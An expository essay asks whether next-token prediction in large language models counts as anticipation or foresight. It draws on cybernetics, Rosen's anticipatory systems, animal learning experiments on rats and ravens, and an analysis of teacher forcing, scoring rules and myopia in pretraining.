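# Whether next-token prediction is anticipation in the sense that marks foresight

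## What does a language model predict, and why is it disputed whether that is anticipation?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that might come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Someone can be very good at predicting how events will continue and still have little idea what would happen if they intervened. So the fact that LLMs are trained to predict doesn't establish that they anticipate, though people often conclude that it does. Pretraining, the first stage of training, clearly exercises the ability to predict what comes next, but it is much less clear whether pretraining or later training also produces the ability to predict the effects of intervening.

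### One token at a time

Jurafsky and Martin's widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) defines a language model as a system that can predict the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. English has roughly one token per word, but text in other languages can have more. The model outputs a probability distribution over all the tokens in its vocabulary rather than a single next token. In the textbook's example, the probabilities after "So long and thanks for" include 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

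To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again. If the program draws "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77. This process, called sampling, repeats until the program draws a token that marks the end of the response. From the second step on, the model's input includes its own earlier output.

The probabilities come from pretraining. Sebastian Raschka explains that the text itself supplies both the inputs and the right answers. In a chunk of five tokens, for example, the first four serve as inputs and the last four as targets, so each target is the token that follows its input. Jurafsky and Martin compare the procedure to a game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described in 1951. A player guesses a hidden passage letter by letter and learns the correct letter after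 each miss. Shannon's player guessed "THE" unaided, but had to be told the first three letters of "ROOM" before guessing the last. Pretraining also adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, slightly after each guess to make the right token more probable in that context. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

Predicting the next word well takes more than grammar. To give "flowers" a high probability after "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by", a network must have learned what roses and dahlias are, and completing "The square root of 4 is" calls for arithmetic. Saying that a model only predicts therefore doesn't imply that it knows nothing.

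During training, the model predicts each token from the original text that precedes it, even if its earlier predictions were wrong. Researchers call this teacher forcing. When the model generates text in use, it continues from its own output. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) warns that people often conflate the two phases.

### From base model to assistant

Pretraining alone produces a base model. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Few members of the public ever use a base model. For The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper ran GPT-2, a small one from 2019, on a laptop. Given the words "who was the president in 1880", it named nobody and continued with an invented passage about a president who resigned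 under fire. Piper attributes this to the training text, in which an answer does not usually follow a question.

A base model can answer a question when an answer is the likely continuation of the text. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a quiz-style prompt that asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with "A:". A good language model will put a high probability on "Charles", and then on "Darwin", because its training text contains many lists of questions with their answers.

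Developers train the base model further to make it dependable. In instruction tuning, the model still predicts the tokens of a fixed text, but the text now consists of instructions with suitable responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, and shifts probability towards the chosen one. Reinforcement learning differs more from Shannon's game because the model writes its own response. A person or a program scores the response, and training makes similar responses more or less likely according to the score. For a mathematics problem, the score may depend only on whether the answer is right.

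All current assistants have been through this sort of training. Anthropic (2026), in its Transparency Hub, reports "substantial post-training" for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) attributes that model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Many of these models also work as agents, so some of the tokens they produce trigger actions such as a web search or a click. Astra can fill in online forms and install and test software.

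Writers disagree about whether "next-token predictor" still describes such a system. Jurafsky and Martin think it does, writing that "it's all just predicting tokens" when a model answers questions and follows instructions. They treat agents as the same thing with actions added to the list of possible tokens. A reader who commented on Piper's article agreed, arguing that later training only shifts the distribution and that almost all the information is in the base model. Piper regards the description as comprehensively misleading, as does the blogger Boris the Brave, who argues in *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026) against inferring from the phrase that a model cannot do some task.

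Much of this dispute is about what a word means. A language model always produces a probability distribution over tokens, from which one is drawn, but what the probabilities represent depends on how the model was trained. In a base model, a probability of 0.44 on "all" estimates how often a text like this one continues with "all". After reinforcement learning, the probability also reflects how well similar responses have scored, and it need not match any frequency in any body of text.

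A training objective may also be a poor guide to what happens inside the trained system. Scott Alexander makes this point in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) by comparing training to evolution. Evolution selected human beings for reproduction, but a person working on a sum is still doing arithmetic.

### Two readings of a slogan

The disputed inference is that LLMs are predictors, so they anticipate. A 2025 interview with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, brought a version of the dispute to a wide audience. Whether the inference holds depends on what "anticipate" means, and the word has two quite different meanings in ordinary speech.

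When someone at dinner begins, "Could you pass me the", a listener expects "salt", but the expectation has no influence on how the sentence ends. A speaker whose friend has just failed an exam could say "You should have started earlier" or "When is the resit?" The speaker imagines the reply to each and asks about the resit because that reply looks better. Most people would say that both the listener and the speaker anticipated something. The claim that next-token prediction is anticipation is close to a tautology in the listener's sense, since pretraining trains a model to expect the next word. In the speaker's sense it is a substantial claim, which does not follow from the fact that a system predicts.

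Technical papers also use "anticipate" in the listener's sense. *Is your LLM a Sequence Model on the Training History?* (2026) starts from an earlier finding that when a network trains on documents in a repeating cycle, its error on a document begins to fall shortly before that document appears again. Researchers named this "anticipatory recovery". The documents follow a fixed schedule that the network's output does not affect.

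Written side by side, the two kinds of prediction look like this, with the vertical bar read as "given":

**Passive prediction:** P(next item | stream so far)

**Action-conditional prediction:** P(outcome | situation, do(action))

The expression do(action) comes from the mathematics of causation and means that someone sets the action by their own choice, rather than observing that it has happened. The action looks the same either way, but it supports different conclusions. Someone who overhears "please stay calm" in a quiet library has reason to suspect a fire, since people mostly say this when there is something to be alarmed about, but someone who says it there on a whim learns nothing about fires by doing so. The second formula also has to be calculated separately for each action open to the predictor, although at most one of those actions will happen.

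Ron Chrisley, in *Some Foundational Issues Concerning Anticipatory Systems*, cautiously connects this kind of prediction with anticipation. He suggests that a system may be able to anticipate more easily if it models how its own output, its environment and its future input are related, but not that anticipation requires such a model.

The third ingredient is selection. The speaker compared the replies that two remarks would probably get and chose between them on that basis. A system can make a full set of conditional predictions without making such a choice. A flood model, for example, can compute how high a river will stand with a sluice open and with it shut, but the engineers decide whether to open it.

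Anticipation in the broad sense is a prediction of something later that affects what a system does now, as when the listener's hand is already moving towards the salt. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen's definition of an anticipatory system is broad in this way. Foresight is anticipation in a more demanding sense, which adds both action-conditional prediction and selection.

The random draw in sampling is not selection, because it involves no comparison between the text that would follow "all" and the text that would follow "the". If a language model makes such comparisons, it makes them before the draw, either inside the network while it computes the probabilities or in reasoning it has already written out.

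### Pretraining and deployed systems

During pretraining, a model is in the listener's position. When it generates text, it is in the speaker's position in at least one respect, because each token it produces becomes part of the text it has to continue. What pretraining rewards can therefore differ from what a deployed system does.

The answers could differ in more than one way. Pretraining might reward only passive prediction and still give a model a good deal of information about the consequences of actions, since the training text describes many actions and their results. Reinforcement learning scores a model's own outputs, so their results can affect the weights, but a score can just as easily instil a habit that involves no weighing of results. OpenAI reports that when a user leaves a question unanswered, Astra proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate and waits for a reply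 on consequential decisions. Either foresight or a trained rule could produce this behavior.

The gap between the two questions has probably widened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation during use, and less from larger models alone. An argument based only on pretraining therefore omits a growing part of what shapes the systems people use.

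### Prediction as a rank of purposeful behaviour

Long before language models existed, people cared about what sort of prediction a machine performs. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would use tracking data to extrapolate where an aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The project failed, but Andrew Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that it gave rise to Wiener's idea that to behave purposefully is to close the gap between the present state of affairs and an intended one. That idea became central to cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and organisms.

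With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the two then drew up a classification meant to cover machines and animals alike. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. A clock does not qualify, orderly as it is, because there is no final condition towards which it strives. A target-seeking torpedo does. Within purposeful behaviour they distinguish these cases:

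| Behaviour | What marks it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | No signal from the goal corrects the movement on its way | A snake striking at a frog |
| Feedback without prediction | Signals from the goal keep correcting the movement | An amoeba following a source |
| First-order prediction | The movement aims at where the target will be | A cat chasing a mouse |
| Second-order prediction | The actor has to foresee the target's path and the missile's | Throwing a stone at a moving target |

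The cat heads for "an extrapolated future position" of the mouse rather than its current one. Shooting with a bow or a sling requires a higher order of prediction. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that other mammals may be limited to low orders, while human beings can reach quite high ones. Prediction thus served as a measure of how advanced a behaviour was, and the word still has some of that prestige. They also concede that each of their divisions picks out one feature arbitrarily and that many other classifications would do.

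In this scheme, prediction is only a refinement of behaviour that already has a goal and corrects itself while pursuing it. The cat, for example, predicts while trying to catch something. A program that guesses the next token of a finished book has no obvious place in it. Pretraining does correct errors, but the corrections change the predictor's weights and do not steer its behaviour towards a target. Anyone who ranks a language model highly because it is called a predictor has therefore assumed that it is goal-directed, which is the point in dispute.

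The difference between the cat and the stone-thrower is close to the difference between the two formulas. Rosenblueth and colleagues treat the cat as extrapolating the mouse's path, which is passive prediction used to guide action. (A real mouse swerves because of the cat, so the example isn't purely passive.) The stone's path depends on the throw, so a thrower who foresees it predicts an effect of their own action. But the description doesn't include choosing between actions. The 1943 classification considers only an object's inputs and outputs, not its internal organisation, so it may not distinguish a thrower who compares several possible throws from one who simply throws from learned habit.

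## What must be added to prediction before it counts as foresight?

We can tell those two throwers apart only by looking at what happens inside them. Robert Rosen's 1985 definition of an anticipatory system is based on what happens inside the system, and later work on anticipation often starts from it.

### Having a prediction and using it

Chrisley quotes the definition in full. An anticipatory system contains a predictive model of itself, its environment or both, and its state changes now "in accord with the model's predictions" about a later time. Chrisley also gives the usual formula, in which S(t) is the state of the system at time t:

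S(t + 1) = F(S(t), S*(t + 1))

Here S*(t + 1) is the system's present prediction of its next state, and F is the rule that determines its actual next state. In a purely reactive system, F would depend only on S(t).

Rosen therefore requires that a system have a prediction and that the prediction affect what the system does. A device that worked out S* and then ignored it would predict without anticipating anything. Chrisley suggests that an internal state counts as an anticipation rather than, say, a memory because of how it is used. If a state makes someone's hand take the right shape for catching a ball, it is reasonable to interpret that state as anticipating a ball. The state must actually have such an effect, so interpreting a stone as an anticipatory system does not make it one.

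In *Anticipatory Systems* (2nd ed., 2012), Rosen explains why his definition of an anticipatory system includes a model. Strictly speaking, an anticipatory system would be one whose present changes depend on future circumstances, and scientists had refused to study such systems because they seemed to put causes after their effects. With a model, the cause lies in the present, because the system responds to its current prediction, which may be wrong. Rosen deliberately left aside how the system acquired its model and whether the model is any good.

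Rosen's definition of anticipation is very broad. In a preface to the second edition, his daughter Judith applies it to the plants around her home in western New York. Native plants begin to go dormant in mid to late August, prompted by cues such as the changing length of the day. Tropical perennials sold there as annuals don't prepare for winter, and they bloom until the first freeze kills them. Growers can also fool a plant, for instance by imitating the cues that make a poinsettia flower so that it blooms in time for Christmas. Judith Rosen takes such errors as evidence that an internal model guides the plant, and she extends the idea to all instinctive behaviour. Even if she is right, no plant works out what would happen if it kept growing into September, and her father's definition doesn't require a comparison between courses of action.

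Even a system that predicts its own behaviour need not consider what would happen if it acted differently. Chrisley points out that a system's outputs often change its later inputs, so the system must predict its outputs to predict its inputs properly. But it only has to predict the outputs it will actually produce. Someone who knows that they always lose their temper with a certain colleague can predict how tomorrow's meeting will go without considering what would happen if they kept calm.

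Some of Rosen's followers also require self-preservation. Soto-Astorga and Letelier, in *Anticipation and Structural Coupling*, list conditions for anticipation in Rosen's sense, among them that the model must run faster than the thing it models and must help to preserve some property of the system that contains it. They class current AI systems, including LLMs, as merely reactive. The self-preservation requirement ties anticipation to living things and may matter a good deal for a theory of life. But it doesn't separate a system that predicts what will happen anyway from one that predicts the effects of its own actions, since a system of the first kind, such as the dormant plant, can also preserve itself.

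### Trying out one's own actions

The psychologist Kenneth Craik described the missing element in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), published in the same year as the cybernetic classification. He proposed that thought works by modelling. A person translates an outside process into symbols, reasons from these to other symbols, and translates the result back into a prediction or a design. An engineer can work out this way whether a bridge will bear a train, without building one bridge after another and sending trains over them.

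Craik did not think this was unique to minds. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys on levers, added up oscillations of different frequencies so that the sum rose and fell as the tide did at a given place. It worked like a tide in the respects that mattered, though it looked nothing like one. Craik also gave the anti-aircraft predictor as an example.

Kelvin's tide predictor is a case of purely passive prediction, because the tide comes in whatever the machine predicts. A living organism, according to Craik, carries a "small-scale model" of both external reality and "its own possible actions", which enables it to "try out various alternatives, conclude which is the best of them" and react to situations before they arise. Similarly, the engineer designing a bridge predicts the result of each of several possible designs and builds the one that does best.

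Half a century later the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Kinds of Minds*, sorted creatures into four levels and put inner trials at the third. *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (Godfrey-Smith, 2018) summarises the scheme. Darwinian creatures adapt only through mutation and natural selection. Skinnerian creatures (after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner) also learn during their lives by trial and error, repeating actions that turn out well. Popperian creatures (after the philosopher Karl Popper) can test an option internally and discard it before acting. Gregorian creatures (after the psychologist Richard Gregory) use tools and words that others have invented.

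A Skinnerian creature is sensitive to the consequences of its actions, but only to past ones. If pressing a lever has brought food, it presses more, and it can do so without expecting food. Success alone is therefore poor evidence of foresight, as the raven experiments below show.

Dennett counts mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians, fish and even many invertebrates as Popperian because he thinks they can "presort their behavioral options". He expects any purely Skinnerian creatures to be simple invertebrates. His evidence includes experiments on latent learning, in which rats explored a maze that contained no food. When the experimenters later put something the rats valued into the maze, these rats found it much more readily than rats that were new to the maze. They had learned their way around without a reward. Behaviourists replied that exploring had satisfied a "curiosity drive" and so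 was its own reward, but Dennett dismisses this as an empty attempt to save their theory.

Still, Dennett's presorting may require less than Craik's trial of alternatives. Some of the mechanisms Dennett mentions use the body "as a sounding board", and one of his examples is a rat that grimaces at the smell of food it takes to be toxic. The rat rejects an option before trying it, but its disgust need not involve a prediction that it will be ill tomorrow. Dennett warns that Popperian creatures only behave as if they had asked themselves what to think about next.

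A finer classification comes from research on artificial agents. Butz, Sigaud and colleagues (2007), in *Anticipations, Brains, Individual and Social Behavior*, restate distinctions that Martin Butz, Olivier Sigaud and Pierre Gérard had drawn in 2003:

- Implicit anticipation: the system only reacts, but evolution or a designer has shaped its reactions so well that it seems to act with the future in view.
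- Payoff anticipation: the system predicts how much reward each available action will bring and can choose on that basis.
- Sensory anticipation: predictions help the system to perceive, for example by directing its attention.
- State anticipation: predictions of future situations guide its decisions and the way it carries them out.

On this scheme, the New York plants could be a case of implicit anticipation. The plant reacts to shortening days, and natural selection has made that reaction suit the coming winter. Judith Rosen would put the model inside the plant. The same observations fit both descriptions, which is a recurring difficulty with behaviour that suits the future.

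### Four conditions

Rosen's definition and Craik's organism together yield four conditions for foresight in the demanding sense:

1. The system predicts something later than the present.
2. The prediction alters what the system does now.
3. The system's predictions differ according to which of its possible actions it takes.
4. The system takes the action it does because of that difference.

Rosen requires a system to make a prediction and use it, which together count as anticipation in the broad sense. Craik also requires the system to consider its own possible actions and choose the best one. Four familiar cases show that a system can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others.

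| | Predicts | Prediction alters present behaviour | Prediction differs by possible action | Action chosen because of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barometer | Only with a reader's help | No | No | No |
| Dog salivating at a bell | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cat heading off a mouse | Yes | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |
| Chess player comparing moves | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A falling barometer is a sign of bad weather, but the person reading it makes the forecast. If the barometer is connected to a motor that winds in an awning when the pressure drops, the whole device arguably anticipates rain. It still has no representation of what would happen to the awning if it were left out.

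Ivan Pavlov rang a bell before feeding his dogs until the bell alone made them salivate. Godfrey-Smith describes this process, classical conditioning, as learning correlations between perceived events, and says it is useful for prediction. The food arrives whether or not the dog salivates, so the dog has nothing to gain from predictions about its own actions. The "yes" for use needs qualifying, because the dog may be responding to the bell more than preparing for food. *Dual nature of anticipatory classically conditioned reactions* argues that some conditioned responses are mainly reactions to the signal, which has taken on new properties through its pairing with the food, and that these responses are not very sensitive to exact timing.

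Pavlovian learning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another, is extremely common. Godfrey-Smith, drawing on a 2013 review of learning in invertebrates, notes that researchers have found it even in the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. The evidence for learning from the results of one's own actions is much patchier. Researchers have reported it in bees and crabs, for example, but not in spiders or wasps, although both are capable of Pavlovian learning. Godfrey-Smith cautions that it is hard to show that an animal cannot learn something, and that negative results often go unpublished. If the pattern holds, though, a great many animals can learn to predict events but cannot learn which of their own actions work.

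The cat steers towards where the mouse is going to be, which requires it to make a prediction and use it. It may also compare two routes round the sofa, but it could intercept the mouse without doing so. The last two entries are therefore marked "not shown" rather than "no".

The chess player sees that taking a pawn would lose the queen and that a quieter move would not, and plays the quieter move for that reason. In a very fast game, the same player may make the same move because the position looks familiar, and an onlooker would see no difference. The conditions for foresight apply to how a particular choice was made, and a person who can meet them does not always do so.

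A system can predict the results of its actions without using those predictions to choose what to do. Butz and colleagues describe how brains appear to predict the sensory results of a movement as soon as the command for it goes out. Real feedback is too slow, so the prediction keeps the movement steady until it arrives. This prediction depends on the action, but the system has already selected the action. They also describe an intermediate case, in which an agent simulates only what its usual behaviour will lead to and does something else if the predicted result looks bad. This takes much less computation than full planning, which considers many possible futures. The agent avoids an action because of its predicted result, but it doesn't know whether what it does instead will turn out better.

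Payoff anticipation is harder to classify. An agent that stores an expected reward for each action and takes the action with the highest one seems to meet all four conditions, since its predictions differ by action and it chooses because they differ. But the stored reward contains no information about what the action will bring about. Similarly, a person may avoid a restaurant because they have a bad feeling about it, having forgotten what happened there. A forecast of a sort guides them, but they don't foresee anything in particular. The condition on possible actions should therefore be read as requiring a prediction of what will happen, not only of how good it will be. This is a choice about how to use the term, and it has the advantage that experimenters can test for the difference.

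### Does the rat know what the lever is for?

The standard test is outcome devaluation, which Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla used on rats in the 1980s. In a typical design, a rat learns to press a lever for one food, such as pellets, and to pull a chain for another, such as sugar water. Then, with no lever or chain present, the experimenters let the rat eat one of the foods and inject it with lithium chloride to make it ill, so that it comes to dislike that food. Finally, the rat gets the lever and chain back, but neither now produces anything.

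Suppose pellets were the food that made the rat ill. Pressing the lever has never had a bad result, so a rat that had merely stored a value for each action would press as readily as before. Rats in these experiments instead favoured the action that used to earn the food they still liked. To do that, a rat has to connect pressing with pellets in particular, and pellets with their current value. The final test has to be run without food because, if pellets still came, the rat could learn from them that pressing now led to something unpleasant, and would need no foresight to stop.

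Butz and Hoffmann (2002), in *Anticipations control behavior*, simulated several of Colwill and Rescorla's rat experiments with ACS2, a learning program that forms anticipations. They concluded that model-free reinforcement learning, which stores the values of actions without a model of what they lead to, could not reproduce the rats' behaviour. Adding a model was enough only if the program also generalised as it learned.

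Rats do not always pass this test. In 1982 Christopher Adams gave some rats 100 rewarded lever presses and others 500 before making the food unpleasant. In the test, the rats with 100 presses cut back, while those with 500 went on pressing. So an action that an animal first chooses for its result can become, with long practice, a habit that no longer depends on that result.

There are limits to what passing the test shows. Godfrey-Smith reports the biologist Björn Brembs's view that most learning from reward can be described as Pavlovian learning, in which the experience of performing an action serves as the signal, as the bell did for Pavlov. This view concerns how the rat acquired its knowledge more than whether the rat uses it, because an animal that has learned that pressing goes with pellets still makes predictions that depend on what it does.

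Devaluation is good evidence that an animal's knowledge of outcomes guides what it does, but weaker evidence that the animal deliberates at the moment of action. Some artificial agents replay past events between tasks and use the replay to update the stored values of their actions. Butz and colleagues remark that one often cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an agent planned on the spot or ran its simulations earlier. A rat might likewise connect the lever with nausea while resting in its cage, and later act on its revised feeling about the lever. Predicted outcomes would still explain its choice, but the rat would have compared them before the choice came up.

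### Ravens, and a simulation that does not look ahead

Planning for a later occasion looks like the clearest sign of foresight, and in 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported that ravens could do it. They trained five ravens to get a reward by opening a puzzle box with a particular tool. The birds then saw the box without the tool, and the experimenters took the box away. An hour later each bird could choose one item from a tray that held the tool and several useless objects, and the box came back 15 minutes after that. Kabadayi and Osvath reported success rates of 86% on this task and 78% on a similar one in which the ravens had to keep a token to exchange later for food. The ravens also coped with delays of up to 17 hours, and often chose the tool over a small immediate reward. They performed about as well as great apes.

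A natural reading is that the birds pictured the box's return and chose the item they were going to need. Johan Lind tested a different explanation in 2018, in *What can associative learning do for planning?* He simulated the raven study, and an earlier study of apes that saved tools for later use, with a learning model that never represents a future event. The model learns two sorts of quantity. One is v, the strength of the tendency to respond to a situation S with a behaviour B. The other is w, the value that a situation has acquired through what tends to follow it. If S′ is the situation that comes next and u(S′) is its inborn value, which is high for food, then each experience changes them as follows:

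Δv(S→B) = α · [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

Δw(S) = α · [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

The learning rate α, which may differ between the two equations, sets how far each experience moves the stored number towards its target.

An invented example shows how this can imitate planning. Suppose food is worth 10, α is one half, and everything else starts at zero. In each round of training, a bird picks up the tool, finds itself at the box with the tool, uses it and gets food. In the first round, picking up the tool gains no strength, because being at the box with the tool has no value yet. But food follows, so the value of being at the box with the tool rises to 5. In the second round, the strength of picking up the tool rises to 2.5, and the value of being at the box with it rises to 7.5. After the third round, the strength of picking up the tool is 5, even though food has never directly followed that action.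 The value has spread backwards from the food, one step at a time, through what psychologists call conditioned reinforcement.

When this bird is offered a tray with no box in sight, it takes the tool, because the useless objects never acquired any value. It does this whether the box comes back in an hour or in 17 hours, since the delay doesn't affect its choice. If the tray also holds a snack with a value of 2, the bird leaves the snack, and an observer might credit it with self-control.

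Lind's simulations reproduced the main patterns within and between the two studies, and he concluded that one cannot rule out associative learning as a complete explanation of the results. This falls well short of showing that ravens don't plan, and Lind did not claim that it did. We would expect a high success rate whether the ravens plan or only learn by association. In Butz and colleagues' terms, the simulated bird has payoff anticipation at most, because it has learned that the tool is worth having but does not predict what the tool will be good for.

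Dennett has argued that one should not attribute comprehension where competence alone would explain the behaviour. Clatterbuck (2018), in *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions*, replies that justifying this rule requires strong assumptions about what kinds of minds there are and how evolution produces them. If planning is common among clever birds, for example, the planning explanation may be likelier even though it assumes a more sophisticated ability. A better experiment would be more useful than a rule about simplicity. One could train ravens as before, spoil the reward for them while the tool is out of sight, and then offer the tray. A bird that relied on stored value would still reach for the tool, whereas a bird that took the tool to get what was in the box should lose interest.

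### Whose word is "anticipation"?

One objection is that the demanding sense is a stipulation, since psychologists of language regularly use "anticipation" for the expectation of a coming word. In a 1999 experiment, Gerry Altmann and Yuki Kamide showed people a picture of a boy among several objects, of which only a cake was edible. When people heard "The boy will eat", their eyes tended to move to the cake before they heard the word "cake". Their prediction changed what they did. They were not choosing between actions based on the consequences, but it would be pedantic to insist that they had not anticipated anything.

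Other fields define anticipation even more broadly. Nadin (2010), in *Anticipation and dynamics*, cites findings that the genetic networks of bacteria can respond to the next event in a familiar sequence before it begins, under a headline that describes the bacteria as planning ahead. Nadin's own definition requires only that a system's current state depend on possible future states as well as on past and present ones. One tradition even ranks model-based anticipation lower. Stepp and Turvey (2009), in *On strong anticipation*, take up its distinction between weak anticipation, which comes from a model and internal simulation, and strong anticipation, which arises from lawful regularities in the way the system ordinarily works. By that standard, Craik's organism anticipates only weakly, because it uses a model of its own possible actions.

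The objection is right that neither English nor science reserves "anticipation" for systems that compare their options, and a reader can say "planning" instead of "foresight" without changing the argument. But the distinction does not depend on the labels. Adams's two groups of rats pressed the same lever for the same food, and only one group pressed less after the food was devalued. That difference determines how an animal behaves when its circumstances change.

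Both uses of "anticipate" are acceptable as long as nobody draws a conclusion in one sense from evidence in the other. The mistake is easy to make because each step sounds harmless. Someone might argue that a listener who expects "cake" anticipates the word, that people who anticipate things think about what their actions will lead to, and that the listener has therefore been doing so. But "anticipate" changes meaning between the first step and the second, so the conclusion is about an ability that the experiment never tested.

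## Does pretraining reward a model for the consequences of what it writes?

Pretraining changes a model's weights in order to reduce one number, the loss, so anything that pretraining rewards has to show up there. For a training text with the tokens x₁, x₂ and so on up to x_T, the loss is a sum with one term per token:

L = −log q(x₁) − log q(x₂ | x₁) − … − log q(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Here q is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. With logarithms to base 2, each term is a loss in bits. The loss is 0 bits when q is 1, 1 bit when q is 1/2, and 2 bits when q is 1/4.

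Every x in the formula comes from the training text, including those to the right of the bar. This is teacher forcing, which *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) traces to a 1989 paper by Ronald Williams and David Zipser. On Jurafsky and Martin's example sentence, it works like this:

1. The training program gives the model "So long and thanks for", and the model returns its probabilities, among them 0.44 for "all" and 0.33 for "the".
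2. The program finds that the next token in the text is "all" and adds −log 0.44, about 1.2 bits, to the loss.
3. The program gives the model "So long and thanks for all". It would do the same if the model had put 99% on "the".

Pretraining never samples a token from the model's probabilities. The program usually processes a whole passage at once, which is possible only because every input is available in advance. A model's output at one position therefore affects only the loss for that prediction, not which token comes next or how hard the rest of the text is to predict.

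Under this arrangement, a model also does best by predicting honestly. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, point out that the loss is the logarithmic scoring rule with its sign reversed. A scoring rule grades a forecast against what happened. The logarithmic rule is strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting the probabilities they believe. But the proof assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, and McCarthy stated it explicitly in 1956. Teacher forcing on a fixed text guarantees that the assumption holds.

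### What steering would cost

An invented example shows what would happen if a model favored words that made later words easier to predict. Suppose 60% of the texts in a collection begin with the word A and 40% with the word B. Four words can follow A, all equally likely, but only one can follow B. For a model that has learned these probabilities, the average loss on the second word is 2 bits when the text begins with A and zero when it begins with B.

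A calibrated model gives A a probability of 0.6. Its average loss on the first word is 0.6 × log(1/0.6) + 0.4 × log(1/0.4), or 0.97 bits. Its average loss on the second word is 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 bits.

Texts that begin with B are much easier to predict, so one might expect a model to gain by favouring B. Suppose it cuts the probability of A to 0.1:

| | First word | Second word | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
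| Fixed text, A at 60% | 0.97 | 1.2 | 2.17 |
| Fixed text, A at 10% | 2.05 | 1.2 | 3.25 |
| Model's own draw becomes the text, A at 10% | 0.47 | 0.2 | 0.67 |

On a fixed text, favouring B more than doubles the model's loss on the first word and doesn't change its loss on the second. This is because 60% of the texts in the collection still start with A, and the model still has to choose among four words each time they do. Favouring B lowers the loss on the second word only in the last row, where a program draws the first word from the model's probabilities and treats the result as the text. A would then come first only a tenth of the time, and if the model always wrote B, its total loss would fall to zero.

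However, moving A from 60% to 59% adds only about 0.0003 bits to the loss, so a real model may well keep biases that small. But the loss does not push them towards B rather than A.

Teacher forcing can also weaken the training for decisions that depend on what comes later. For example, a text might give a map of paths leading out from a crossroads, name a destination and then list the steps of the route. Choosing the first step requires working out which path reaches the destination. Once the text has revealed that step, the model can predict the others by following the path. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* calls this the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) explains that the crucial early choice then gets too little training signal, and that errors can accumulate when the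 model has to continue from its own output.

### Three kinds of short-sightedness

People often say that pretraining makes models short-sighted, because each prediction concerns only the next token. The 2023 post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* separates three things this could mean:

- Cognitive myopia: the model does not consider the future at all.
- Value myopia: only the accuracy of the next prediction counts.
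- Consequence-blindness: the model acts without regard to the effects of its actions.

Considering the future often helps a model predict the next token, so pretraining does not favour cognitive myopia. In a record of a chess game between strong players, for example, a model can better predict a move if it can work out the likely replies. The loss rewards that work even though it scores only one move at a time.

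Pretraining avoids value myopia because of how transformers, the networks behind LLMs, are built. At each position in a text, a transformer computes internal values that are available at later positions through a mechanism called attention. When a later prediction is wrong, training also adjusts the earlier computations that fed into it. In the post's example, the token after "The Eiffel Tower" is almost certainly "is", but models already start retrieving facts about the tower, such as where it stands, which are useful only for later predictions.

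The post concludes that a model will implicitly sacrifice some accuracy on the next token for accuracy over the whole sequence. A commenter asked whether this would hold for a model with unlimited capacity, and others replied that it would not. A network can do only so much computation at each position, and computation used to prepare for later tokens is unavailable for the current one. The model's guess at the current token may therefore be less accurate, but training doesn't bias the guess towards words that would make the rest of the text easier to predict, as steering would.

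The post also describes informal experiments at Conjecture, an AI safety company, with transformers whose early computations received no training signal from later predictions. This did little harm to a model with 117 million weights, but the harm grew with model size, up to 1.5 billion weights. The post gives no figures and warns against treating the experiments as strong evidence, but more careful measurements of look-ahead now exist.

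The only kind of short-sightedness in pretraining is consequence-blindness. The training text exists before the model makes any prediction, so a prediction's consequences don't affect the loss. According to the post, people very often confuse predicting accurately with steering the text to make it easier to predict.

### A model in three parts

A comment under *How LLMs are and are not myopic* makes the difference precise with a toy model. Each training example has an input x, a first target z₁ and a second target z₂. The model has a shared part, f, and a separate part for each prediction:

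y = f(x)

prediction of z₁ = g₁(y)

prediction of z₂ = g₂(y, z₁)

Training adjusts g₁ to reduce the error on z₁, g₂ to reduce the error on z₂, and f to reduce both. As in teacher forcing, g₂ receives the true z₁ rather than the model's guess.

Suppose z₂ is always 0 when z₁ is 0, but is hard to predict otherwise. Training will not make g₁ predict 0 more often than it should, for the same reason that the model in the earlier example gains nothing by favouring B.

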